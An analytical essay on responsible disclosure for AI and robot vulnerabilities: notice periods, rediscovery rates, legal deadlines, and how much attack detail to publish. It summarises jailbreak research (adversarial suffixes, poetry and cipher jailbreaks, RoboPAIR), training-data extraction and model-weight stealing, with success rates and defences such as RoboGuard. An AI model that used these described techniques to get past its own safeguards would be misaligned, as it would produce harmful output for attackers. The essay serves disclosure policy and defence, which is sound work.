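The value of *r* depends mainly on rediscovery, which two 2017 studies estimated quite differently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation) used records of more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, Harvard) examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other heavily studied software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

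Some of the difference comes from the samples. People keep an exploit secret when they expect it to last, so RAND's collection probably held flaws that were hard to find. The Harvard study counted duplicate reports in products that many people were searching at once. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both estimates may be too low.

These rates can replace the assumed value of *r* if the model also lets the danger grow over time. The longer a flaw stays secret, the more likely it is that someone else has found it. If that chance grows by *h* a day, and an attacker who finds the flaw does one unit of harm a day from then on, the expected harm over *T* days is roughly *hT*²/2, so doubling the wait quadruples the harm. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats everyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker, when many of them report it.

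At RAND's rate, staying silent for 400 days causes an estimated harm of about 13, compared with between 34 and 45 at Harvard's rate. Publishing on day 90 with a fix on day 120 causes about 31 or 32 at either rate, nearly all of it during the 30 days when the flaw is public but unfixed. Silence is therefore much less harmful at RAND's rate, while publication is less harmful at Harvard's, though only slightly at the lower end of its range. Even before AI changed the numbers, the right notice period was less certain than the 90-day custom suggested.

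### Whether AI has made the old estimates obsolete

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a post in which Anthropic wrote that it was seeing more rediscovery, and that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another". Models trained in similar ways may well find the same mistakes, but the quoted passage gives no rate, and Anthropic's claim would be more useful with one that others could compare with the 2017 studies.

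Other evidence supports this. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. The total number of reports has probably risen too, so the chance that any one flaw has a second finder may have grown by much less. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a serious flaw in a company's payment system and learned that ten people had reported it before him, all within about six weeks.

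*Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, published in March 2026, provides the most direct evidence about robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, including Laflamme and Ruikai, used an AI tool to examine three products: a Hookii robot mower, a Hypershell exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. They gave the tool only each product's name. It looked for ways to break in and tested them, while a person guided the work and stepped in when a test might affect the maker's servers.

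Using the tool, they found 38 flaws in about seven hours: nine in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. One set of flaws gave access to at least 267 mowers at once. Another could let a stranger nearby switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass.

The researchers claim in the study's abstract that this would once have taken months, but they estimate 33 hours for human experts. Neither time comes from a controlled test, and two of the exoskeleton flaws lack a working demonstration. The company behind the study also develops the tool and sells robot security. It is safer to conclude that AI made the search a few times faster and that less specialised people can now attempt it.

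In the study, a separate team of people examined the exoskeleton without having the tool lead the work and got similar results in about five hours. The study does not report how many of the flaws were the same. But if two teams can each find serious flaws in a robot within a day, an attacker probably can too, so a finder should not count on such a flaw staying secret for 90 days.

The researchers tried to contact all three makers and got discouraging responses. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers gave no dates for these messages, but they cited a log from the mower dated 29 December 2025. If they wrote to Hookii after finishing their tests, as they describe, the company had about three months at most before publication. They also chose not to request CVEs, arguing that the system no longer does much to get flaws fixed. They may be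 right about the makers, but CVEs also help owners.

The 2017 estimates are therefore probably too low for flaws that an AI tool can find quickly, though nobody has published a rate to replace them. Suppose an attacker finds half of all such flaws within 90 days, which is a deliberately high guess. Attackers would then have an average of about 25 days to exploit a flaw kept secret for 90 days, compared with 3 days for one kept secret for 30. The shorter limit is better if the vendor can fix the flaw within 30 days. If the vendor needs 60 days, publishing on day 30 gives attackers an average of 33 days before the fix, while waiting for the fix gives them 12. Even with this much rediscovery, a shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner.

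### Whether vendors can meet 30 days

The experience of GNOME, a project that makes free desktop software, suggests that some disclosure deadlines can be shortened. According to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*, GNOME's security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, found that maintainers either fixed flaws within one to three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline. The last two months achieved very little, so GNOME cut the deadline to 30 days for reports from August 2026.

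Anthropic's figures are less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. The final share should be higher, because many of the reports may have been recent and some of the 3,225 sent to maintainers without independent checking were probably false alarms. But maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, far more than they had fixed, which suggests that many of them had read the report but lacked the time to act on it, and a tighter deadline would not give volunteers more time.

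Critics of the new limits make this point more strongly. ITPro quotes researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports vendors' warnings that an immediate switch could expose unfixed flaws, force vendors to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or lead some vendors to stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the change over 14 months. That addresses the worry about unfixed flaws better than the worry about priorities, because vendors may still put a report with a fixed deadline ahead of a more serious one that has none.

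A universal 30-day limit looks too short for robots. Unitree's security team cooperated with Laflamme on the Go2 but still took 118 days from his first message to release the update. If he had published on day 30, attackers would have had the details for 88 days before owners had a fix. With *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, the total harm would have been 91, compared with about 12 if he had waited for the update. Even with *r* five times as high, at 0.5, the harm would have been 103 with early publication and 59 with waiting.

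A finder can set different publication dates for different kinds of repair. Thirty days is often reasonable when the maker can close the flaw on its own servers, as Pudu did within days of seeing the report. For a flaw in the robot's software, 90 days is a sensible starting point if the maker replies, and the finder can extend it when the maker has a tested update and a release date. A finder who found the flaw in an afternoon with an AI tool should lean towards a shorter period and should warn operators privately well before publishing. If there is evidence of attacks, the finder should ask for immediate precautions and stop treating the flaw as a secret.

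### Laws and conferences that set their own dates

The finder's timetable may also conflict with a legal one. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital components to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. It sends these reports to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

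These duties fall on the maker, and a finder's own demonstration does not trigger them. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who takes over their own robot mower is not a malicious actor. But a finder who has seen signs of real attacks should put them at the top of the report, because that evidence may trigger the 24-hour deadline and get owners a warning much sooner than any negotiated date.

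China's *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products*, in force since September 2021, require a vendor in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. A foreign finder who reports a flaw to Unitree, DJI or Pudu can expect the Chinese government to know about it within the week. If the finder thinks state hackers might use the flaw, *r* rises once the government knows. This is a reason to give a Chinese maker a shorter notice period, but not a good reason to withhold the report, because only the maker can repair the robot.

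The same rules bar finders in China from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, unless they have assessed the need with the vendor and reported to the authorities. Finders also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor. A researcher in Shenzhen who finds a flaw in a robot made there could therefore break the law by sending the details to CERT/CC or to a hospital abroad. The researcher also can't credibly threaten to publish on day 90.

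Academic conferences are more flexible. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has told authors that 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations, and that longer periods should be exceptional. Peer review often takes longer than that, so telling the vendor before submitting a paper usually gives enough notice. But a preprint can put the whole attack online months before the conference, so the finder should count the notice period back from the day the preprint goes up, and should report the flaw as soon as it is confirmed rather than when the paper is ready.

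## Deciding how much of an attack to publish

A finder who has a publication date still has to decide what to publish. The vendor should already have the working attack, because engineers can't test a repair without it, but everyone else may need much less detail.

### Six levels of release

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What other scientists can't check |
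|---|---|---|---|
| The existence of a flaw | A reason to limit use of the product | A hint about where to look | Anything, including whether the flaw is real |
| The class of flaw | A kind of input to test for and filter | A starting point, and sometimes the whole attack | How often the attack works |
| Results without prompts | A way to see which products are weakest | A choice of target | Whether the prompts were fair and the answers harmful |
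| The method, with examples removed | Enough to rebuild the attack and test a repair | The same, after some work | The exact figures |
| Full details, for vetted researchers only | An independent check of the claims | Nothing, unless somebody leaks them | Everything, if they are not admitted |
| Full code and prompts | A ready-made test | A ready-made attack | Very little, while the same version of the product is available |

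A finder can combine these levels, for example by publishing the results but offering the prompts only to vetted researchers. The RoboPAIR team published its method and some working prompts, but may never have released its code.

How much work it takes to turn a description of a flaw into an attack depends on the flaw. Someone who reads that a robot fails to check what it receives over Bluetooth still has days of work to do, while someone who reads that a chatbot obeys requests in a certain style may be able to attack it in minutes.

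However much of the attack the finder publishes, they can leave out the harmful answers the model gave. Engineers need to know that a prompt produced instructions for a weapon, but they rarely need a public copy of those instructions.

AI researchers were arguing about partial release before chatbots became common. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the largest one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August two computer science graduates had built and released a model the same size as the full version. Staged release gave OpenAI time to watch how people used each version, but it suits attacks less well because an attacker may need only the first working example.

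In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work and that conferences set up a separate review for high-risk papers. This was sensible advice, but it did not cover which parts of a jailbreak to leave out of a paper. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, found that some papers released their code openly, some delayed it and some included a disclosure statement. The survey called for a more uniform norm but did not specify which practice was right.

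### Releasing the method without the prompts

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which presented a program for finding strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests. They ran the search on small models that anyone could download, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial models too. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude.

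Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, though they gave no dates. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result. They released their code but, to reduce harm, avoided quoting complete prompts.

Leaving out the prompts can't have slowed attackers much, because anyone with the code could generate new strings even if the companies blocked the ones they had seen. Withholding the code would have slowed attackers more, but other scientists needed it to check the central claim, that a program could find such strings automatically.

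Zou and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their attack. The first was that it would add little harm "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread. That was reasonable in 2023, and they admitted that the risk would grow as models began to act on their own. The second was that the technique was simple and any dedicated team would have found it. This is less convincing, because their own tests suggest that it had been hard to find. On one test, the best earlier method succeeded 25% of the time and theirs 88%, largely because of a design change they called seemingly minor. An attack can look obvious once someone has found it, so finders should be careful about judging how easily others would rediscover it by how simple it looks.

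*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (April 2026) went a little further in removing examples. It describes a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that presents a harmful request as a pattern for the model to complete. The researchers gave OpenAI the full technical details, results and prompt templates before publication. In the paper, they removed the harmful examples from the templates, shortened the model's answers and paraphrased the most sensitive one, which concerned a weapon. They argued that hiding the method would add little security. Their disclosure statement gives no dates and mentions no fix, but the paper names some OpenAI models that resisted the attack, so anyone running a product on GPT-5.4 could switch to one of those without waiting for a fix.

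Removing the examples did not stop other people from using the method. In September, *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reported using it on a different company's models, which complied with 80% to 90% of generally harmful requests and 97% to 100% of requests for help with financial abuse. It was good for science that a second group confirmed and extended the result within five months, but an attacker could have done the same. The April disclosure statement names only OpenAI, so the second company may have had no warning.

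The September researchers released their success rates and test software but not the harmful answers. They also reported that adapting the attack to a less widely used language weakened it, a fairly safe result to publish because it discourages attackers from trying. They wrote only that they followed "a responsible-disclosure posture" towards the affected companies, which is less informative than saying whom they told and when.

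### Publishing the whole attack after a notice period

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print passages from its training data, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered on 11 July 2023. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained personal information the model had memorised, such as phone numbers and addresses.

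The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August, allowed 90 days for a response and then published the method in full. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied.

Nasr and colleagues held the flaw for 50 days before reporting it. During that time other people found the same trick, and in early August several of them described it publicly without realising that the text came from the training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't realised this at first either, so they probably spent some of the 50 days working out what they had found. By the time OpenAI received the report, anyone could read how to perform the trick, but the fact that it revealed training data was still secret. When a method is already public, there is little point in a finder guarding it, but it may still be worth keeping the consequence private until the vendor has responded.

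Nasr and colleagues believed it was safe to publish after 90 days, but they did not describe a fix. OpenAI could block the request used in the attack, but the memorised text would probably still be in the model. The researchers gave the openings of 1,000 extracted passages to a related OpenAI model that had less chatbot training, and it continued 75% of them correctly, compared with 3.5% for the ChatGPT model. This suggests that chatbot training had mostly hidden the memorised text instead of removing it.

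The paper was therefore most useful to people building other systems. It warned them not to train models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards, advice they could have followed without knowing how the attack worked. Scientists needed the method more, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Nasr and colleagues had to compare ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web. A reader who doubted the match could repeat the attack and search for the passages.

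The companies could do more about the flaw described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every possible next word. The lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts someone tries. Someone who collects enough of these lists can count the directions to find *h*, the model's width. They can also recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

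The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers then published the method with a list of possible defences. They did not say how long this took.

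Carlini and colleagues withheld one result at OpenAI's request, the width of the GPT-3.5 models. They published the widths of three older models because OpenAI had retired those models. Readers have to trust the researchers and OpenAI that the withheld figure was right, but they can check the method, because the researchers also tried it on six models whose true widths were public. Its estimates were within one of the correct width for five of the six.

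Other finders could copy this arrangement if their attack also works on a public model. They can publish full results for that model and leave out the sensitive details of the commercial one. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works on a public model may also work on the commercial one. Most finders will also struggle to get this much cooperation; one of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and many of the others at Google DeepMind.

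Another group found the same flaw at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that attackers would find it too. Independent discovery is better evidence that others will find a flaw than the finder's feeling that the idea is simple.

### Withholding prompts when the idea is enough

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reported that chatbots often answered harmful requests written as verse. The researchers wrote 20 poems and tried them on 25 models from nine companies, with an average success rate of 62%. They also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the success rate from 8% to 43%.

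The researchers published the results for every model and every type of harm, but withheld the attack poems and printed a harmless one about baking a cake. Farrant (2025), in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, reports that the researchers contacted all the companies before publication and offered them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had replied by 1 December, saying it was reviewing the study. The other companies may still have acted on the warning.

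In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the researchers said that the poems were too dangerous to share, but that the technique was "probably easier than one might think". Futurism's *Under Wraps* quotes Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, calling it something "that almost everybody can do". If he is right, keeping 20 poems secret did little to protect anyone, because readers can learn the idea from the paper's title and the form from the cake poem. The next month another paper, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), applied the idea in Portuguese, which the original study had not covered.

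Secrecy was easiest to defend for the eight poems about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because saving an attacker even a little effort there could matter. The case was weaker for the other poems, such as the three about manipulating people.

It also made the study harder to check. Readers can find some mistakes because the results for each model are public. For example, the text gives the success rate on Anthropic's models as 45% to 55%, but the table shows 10% to 45%. But readers can't tell whether each poem still asked for the same harmful thing, or whether the answers would have helped a criminal. The scoring rules counted an answer as unsafe if the model merely went along with a harmful request. With only 20 poems, one doubtful answer changes a model's score by five percentage points.

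Releasing a few of the milder poems with the models' answers would have let others judge the scoring. If the technique is as easy as the researchers say, attackers would have gained almost nothing.

In March 2026, *ADVERSA* (2026) reported jailbreaking models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the successful prompts from the public but offered them to researchers on request. Unusually, the author told none of the three companies, because the general approaches that worked were already well known.

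These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording was useful enough to attackers to be worth hiding, it was also worth sending to the companies. That would have taken three emails, and the companies could have added the wording to their tests.

### Letting vetted researchers check the rest

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of sharing evidence selectively. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It gave each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then altered by the jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to about 19%.

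MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, the scoring rules and the error rates of the models that judged the answers. It also published results for each type of harm and attack, averaged over all eight models. It withheld the names of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code and each model's results by type of harm. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the complete evidence.

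MLCommons withheld the prompts partly to keep them from attackers, and partly because it was concerned that developers would train their models on them, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer. An individual finder faces a similar problem when a vendor blocks only the reported wording and announces a fix. The finder can leave a few variants of the attack out of the first report, test them once the vendor thinks the fix is complete, and then report them too.

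Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the main obstacle for attackers was a lack of information or a lack of materials. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish more than averages over all the models.

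MLCommons reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation after equally careful consideration. Child-safety experts advised it that results for each model would help organisations that deal with such abuse. It therefore expects to publish those results, but only with margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. A severe harm can be a reason to publish more if somebody outside the vendor can use the information to prevent it. It is also a reason to get the figures right, because a wrong one could lead abusers to a weak model or give people false confidence in another.

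Vetted access would help with the poetry study's main weakness. Maple and colleagues compared their judge models with human ratings and found that the models tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues also had people check 600 answers and believe their figures understate the problem. An outside reviewer with the poems and answers could test that.

The arrangement depends on who gets access. Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack code, by a member of MLCommons. Sceptics will want a reviewer with no stake in the result, even if the member is competent. A finder without an organisation's backing could ask an uninvolved university group to repeat the main experiment and report whether it succeeded.

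### When nobody can fix the flaw

Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could properly fix the weakness they had found. Similar attacks on image recognition had existed for years, and developers rarely used the best defences because they were slow, made the systems less accurate and stopped only some attacks. Piao and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether models can be "patched" at all.

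A notice period can still be useful because vendors have other ways to reduce the harm. They can filter out the reported wording and close variants. They can monitor for attempts, which may also reveal whether someone was using the attack before the finder reported it, and suspend the accounts responsible. And they can limit what the product does, as Unitree could have done with the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

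All of these have drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that removing the setting their attack relied on would also take it away from customers with good uses for it. Filters can also fail. Zou and colleagues got past what appeared to be a filter on Claude by first playing a word game with the chatbot.

But a vendor can often do these things in days or weeks, so the finder should ask which ones it plans and by what date. The finder should publish once those are in place rather than wait for a complete fix, which may never come.

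Waiting to publish sometimes achieves nothing. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable, as they did with Nvidia's Dolphins. The finder can first warn companies that host the model for many users, so they can add filters, but then has little reason to delay. There is also little reason to delay if attackers are already using the method or the vendor has decided not to act.

A vendor's silence is harder to interpret. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies jailbreaks that use coded text. The team wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They got no meaningful answer, so they wrote to individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom replied and promised to pass on a detailed report. They also told OpenAI on 20 May. OpenAI thanked them and forwarded the findings internally, but they heard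 nothing more. The paper appeared in September.

Engineers at either company may have been working on the problem all that time, but a finder who can't tell has no way to judge whether another month would help. Waiting about four months after the last report was long enough. A vendor that wants more time should at least tell the finder how it is using that time.

When no fix is coming, leaving out the attack method can make publishing a flaw safer than keeping it secret. Suppose that publishing the full attack makes the flaw ten times as dangerous. Owners' precautions would then have to prevent more than 90% of the harm for publication to be safer than silence. If a shorter notice that gives the consequence and the precautions, but not the method, makes the flaw only three times as dangerous, the precautions would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm.

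A shorter notice that leaves out the details of an attack works when owners can protect themselves without those details. If the description alone is enough to carry out the attack, the shorter notice is barely safer than the full one.

### A procedure for choosing

A finder can settle most cases with four questions, in this order:

1. **Can anyone fix the flaw?** If so, the finder should wait for the fix, within the notice period, and then publish the method. The code can follow once most owners have installed the update. If not, the finder should set the date by when the vendor's filters, monitoring and limits will be ready.

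2. **Who needs the details to defend themselves?** Owners usually need only the consequence and the precautions. Developers of similar products need the method so that they can test for the same flaw. Scientists need enough to check the main claim, and a result on a public model may be enough for that.

3. **How easily could someone rebuild the attack from the summary?** The finder can give a draft title and abstract to a trusted colleague who has not seen the attack, and ask them to reproduce it on a test system. If they succeed within a day, leaving out the prompts will protect very little. If they fail after a week, holding back the method or the code would probably slow attackers down.

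4. **What is the worst realistic harm?** If the attack could kill people, the finder should publish less and offer the rest to vetted researchers. If it only makes a chatbot swear, there is little reason to hold anything back. When in doubt, it is better to start with less, because a finder can add details later but can't withdraw them.

Some flaws are dangerous but too simple to hide by leaving out details. A hospital robot that obeys anyone claiming to be a maintenance engineer could hurt a patient, which is a reason to publish little. But that description is enough to carry out the attack, so removing the exact wording from a paper would make no difference. The finder has to control the risk through timing. They should give the vendors the full report, ask the maker to warn every hospital privately, and describe the flaw in public only after the hospitals have had time to restrict who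 can command the robot. By then they may as well publish the method too, so that other robot makers can test for it.

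## Whether publishing strong attacks helps defenders

People who advise publishing an attack method, even after a delay, assume that somebody will use it to build better defences. Robey and colleagues gave this as a reason for publishing RoboPAIR, which had succeeded in every attempt on three systems.

The claim is that published attacks lead to defences that prevent more harm than publication adds. For this to be true, people who could defend a system must read the work, be able to act on it, and do so, and they must be people who would not have learned the same thing otherwise. Under coordinated disclosure the vendor already has a private report, so a fix the vendor would have made anyway is not a benefit of publication. The benefits are limited to what publication adds, such as pressure on a slow vendor, a warning to owners or a lesson for other makers.

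Even if each of these four conditions is likely to hold, it can still be unlikely that all four do. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all four hold is then only about 24%. If the resulting defence would prevent 100 units of harm, publishing has an expected benefit of about 24 units, so it does more harm than good on average if it adds more than 24 units of harm.

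### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a theory of whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the result themselves or can't apply it. Attackers of middling ability gain most, because they can use a published result but could not have found it. Releasing code extends the benefit to less skilled attackers. The gain to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

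Software does well by these standards. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it, and it removes the flaw completely. Attackers also find many software flaws on their own, so keeping them secret gives little protection.

Publishing an attack does little to help defenders when the flaw is hard to fix, as it is with locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing attacks was normal in computer security.

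Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse resembles the locks. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They give no measurements and deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science.

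Their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because they wrote mostly about people who use AI as a tool against others. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself, which usually has a developer who can change it. Their factors are still useful for comparing the two kinds of robot flaw.

| Factor | Flaw in a robot's own software | Jailbreak of an LLM-controlled robot |
|---|---|---|
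| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, especially with AI tools | Very likely, since simple rephrasing often works |
| Can attackers use the publication? | Yes, with some skill, or easily if it includes code | Yes, often from the description alone |
| Would defenders know anyway? | The maker would, from the private report; owners often would not | Model developers know about jailbreaks; some robot makers and owners may not |
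| Does a good solution exist? | Usually a complete one | Filters and limits on movement, which help only partly |
| Does the solution spread cheaply? | Yes on the maker's servers, slowly on the robots | Yes for a hosted model, but each maker must add its own limits |

Publishing a software flaw is likely to help defenders once a fix exists and owners have had time to install it. Publishing a jailbreak probably matters less to either side, because attackers could have worked out most of it themselves and defenders cannot fully fix it.

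### Attacks as training material

Image recognition provides the clearest case of an attack becoming part of a defence. The attacker changes an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the model mislabels it. In adversarial training, the developer uses this attack to alter training images and teaches the model to label them correctly.

The developer looks for the model weights *θ* that minimise the average of max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*). Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *L* measures the model's error, and the maximum covers every change *δ* below a set size. The attack is the search for the *δ* that causes the largest error. A stronger attack finds a *δ* that causes a larger error, so the model trains on harder examples.

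Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) concluded from this history, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, that models trained on a fixed set of old or weak attacks quickly failed against new ones. Training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. This supports publishing attack methods more than publishing lists of successful examples. The practical benefit was smaller than the scientific one, because developers seldom used the best of these defences.

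Researchers defending chatbots have also drawn heavily on public attacks. Some train the model itself on examples of attacks, as in a defence called Circuit Breakers. Others train a separate filter on known jailbreaks and harmless requests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that keeps updating its own store of knowledge about attacks, and reports that the filter detected 93.1% of incoming attacks from more than ten families.

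However, a filter that recognises published prompts mostly stops people who copy them, and many of those people have the prompts only because somebody published them. Blocking those people undoes harm that publication caused. For publication to be a net gain for defenders, the filter must also stop unpublished attacks.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and four colleagues created the RoboPAIR attack and also built RoboGuard, a defence that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard relies on a second language model that never sees the user's words, so a user can't jailbreak it by talking to the robot.

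The person setting up the robot gives this second model a few general rules, which in the tests were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The model also receives a list of the robot's commands and a map of nearby places and objects, which the robot updates as it moves. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in that place and writes the answer in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. If a person is in region 2, for example, the result might be "never go to region 2".

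An ordinary program then translates the robot's plan into the same language and checks it action by action. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the program replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the resulting plan always satisfies the written rules. RoboGuard can therefore fail only if the language model writes the wrong rules, for instance because it fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

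RoboGuard was tested in simulation with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment. Some tests used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request placed in a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
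| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's responses | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

In tests on a real Jackal, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to zero over 35 harmful requests, and the robot still completed all ten of its safe tasks. In one set of simulated tests, removing RoboGuard's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, so it can't protect a person the robot fails to notice.

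These results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about whether publishing attacks helps defenders. The team had invented RoboPAIR, so they could have built RoboGuard without telling anyone else about the attack. Their work supports the narrower claim that developing an attack helps its developers design a defence.

Tests by outsiders are better evidence. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot defences against RoboPAIR and four other published attacks in a simulated household, using 300 unsafe instructions involving dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Without a defence, the attacks caused the intended harm 47.7% of the time on average. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.9%. Against RoboPAIR alone, RoboGuard reduced the rate only from 49.7% to 29.4%.

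RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the attacks, so blocking can account for at most 18 of the 24 percentage points by which harm fell. The rest may reflect chance differences between runs. The test was also quite unlike RoboGuard's own, which mostly concerned where a robot went and what it did to people. The rules may have been poorly suited to household accidents. Even so, a robot maker that had read only the original paper would probably have expected much better protection.

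The comparison also showed, surprisingly, that defences often did worse when they could see through the robot's camera. One defence, EMBGuard, missed 33% of attacks when it checked only the instruction's text and 64% when it also checked the image. Researchers at a different university found this because other people had published their attacks, which is the sort of benefit we would expect if publishing strong attacks helps defenders.

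Other researchers are also using the published work. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) discusses RoboGuard among the existing defences for robots. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that its defence cut the success rate of a published role-playing attack to 5.22%. But Wang and colleagues observed that every such method had strong reported results in its own setting, so the 5.22% figure also needs independent testing.

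### Attacks after publication

Whether publication helps defenders also depends on how many attacks it adds. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using records from 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, set up to record attacks. The records covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 software flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one while it was secret, public but unpatched, or patched. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

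The researchers compared attacks on each flaw over time with attacks on flaws that stayed secret, and found that publishing an unpatched flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Nearly all of that increase came from the first three of their eight comparisons, and in the other five, publication made almost no difference on average. The increase was only 0.11 in a statistical model that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. In the raw averages, secret flaws had slightly more attacks per day (0.55) than published ones (0.45).

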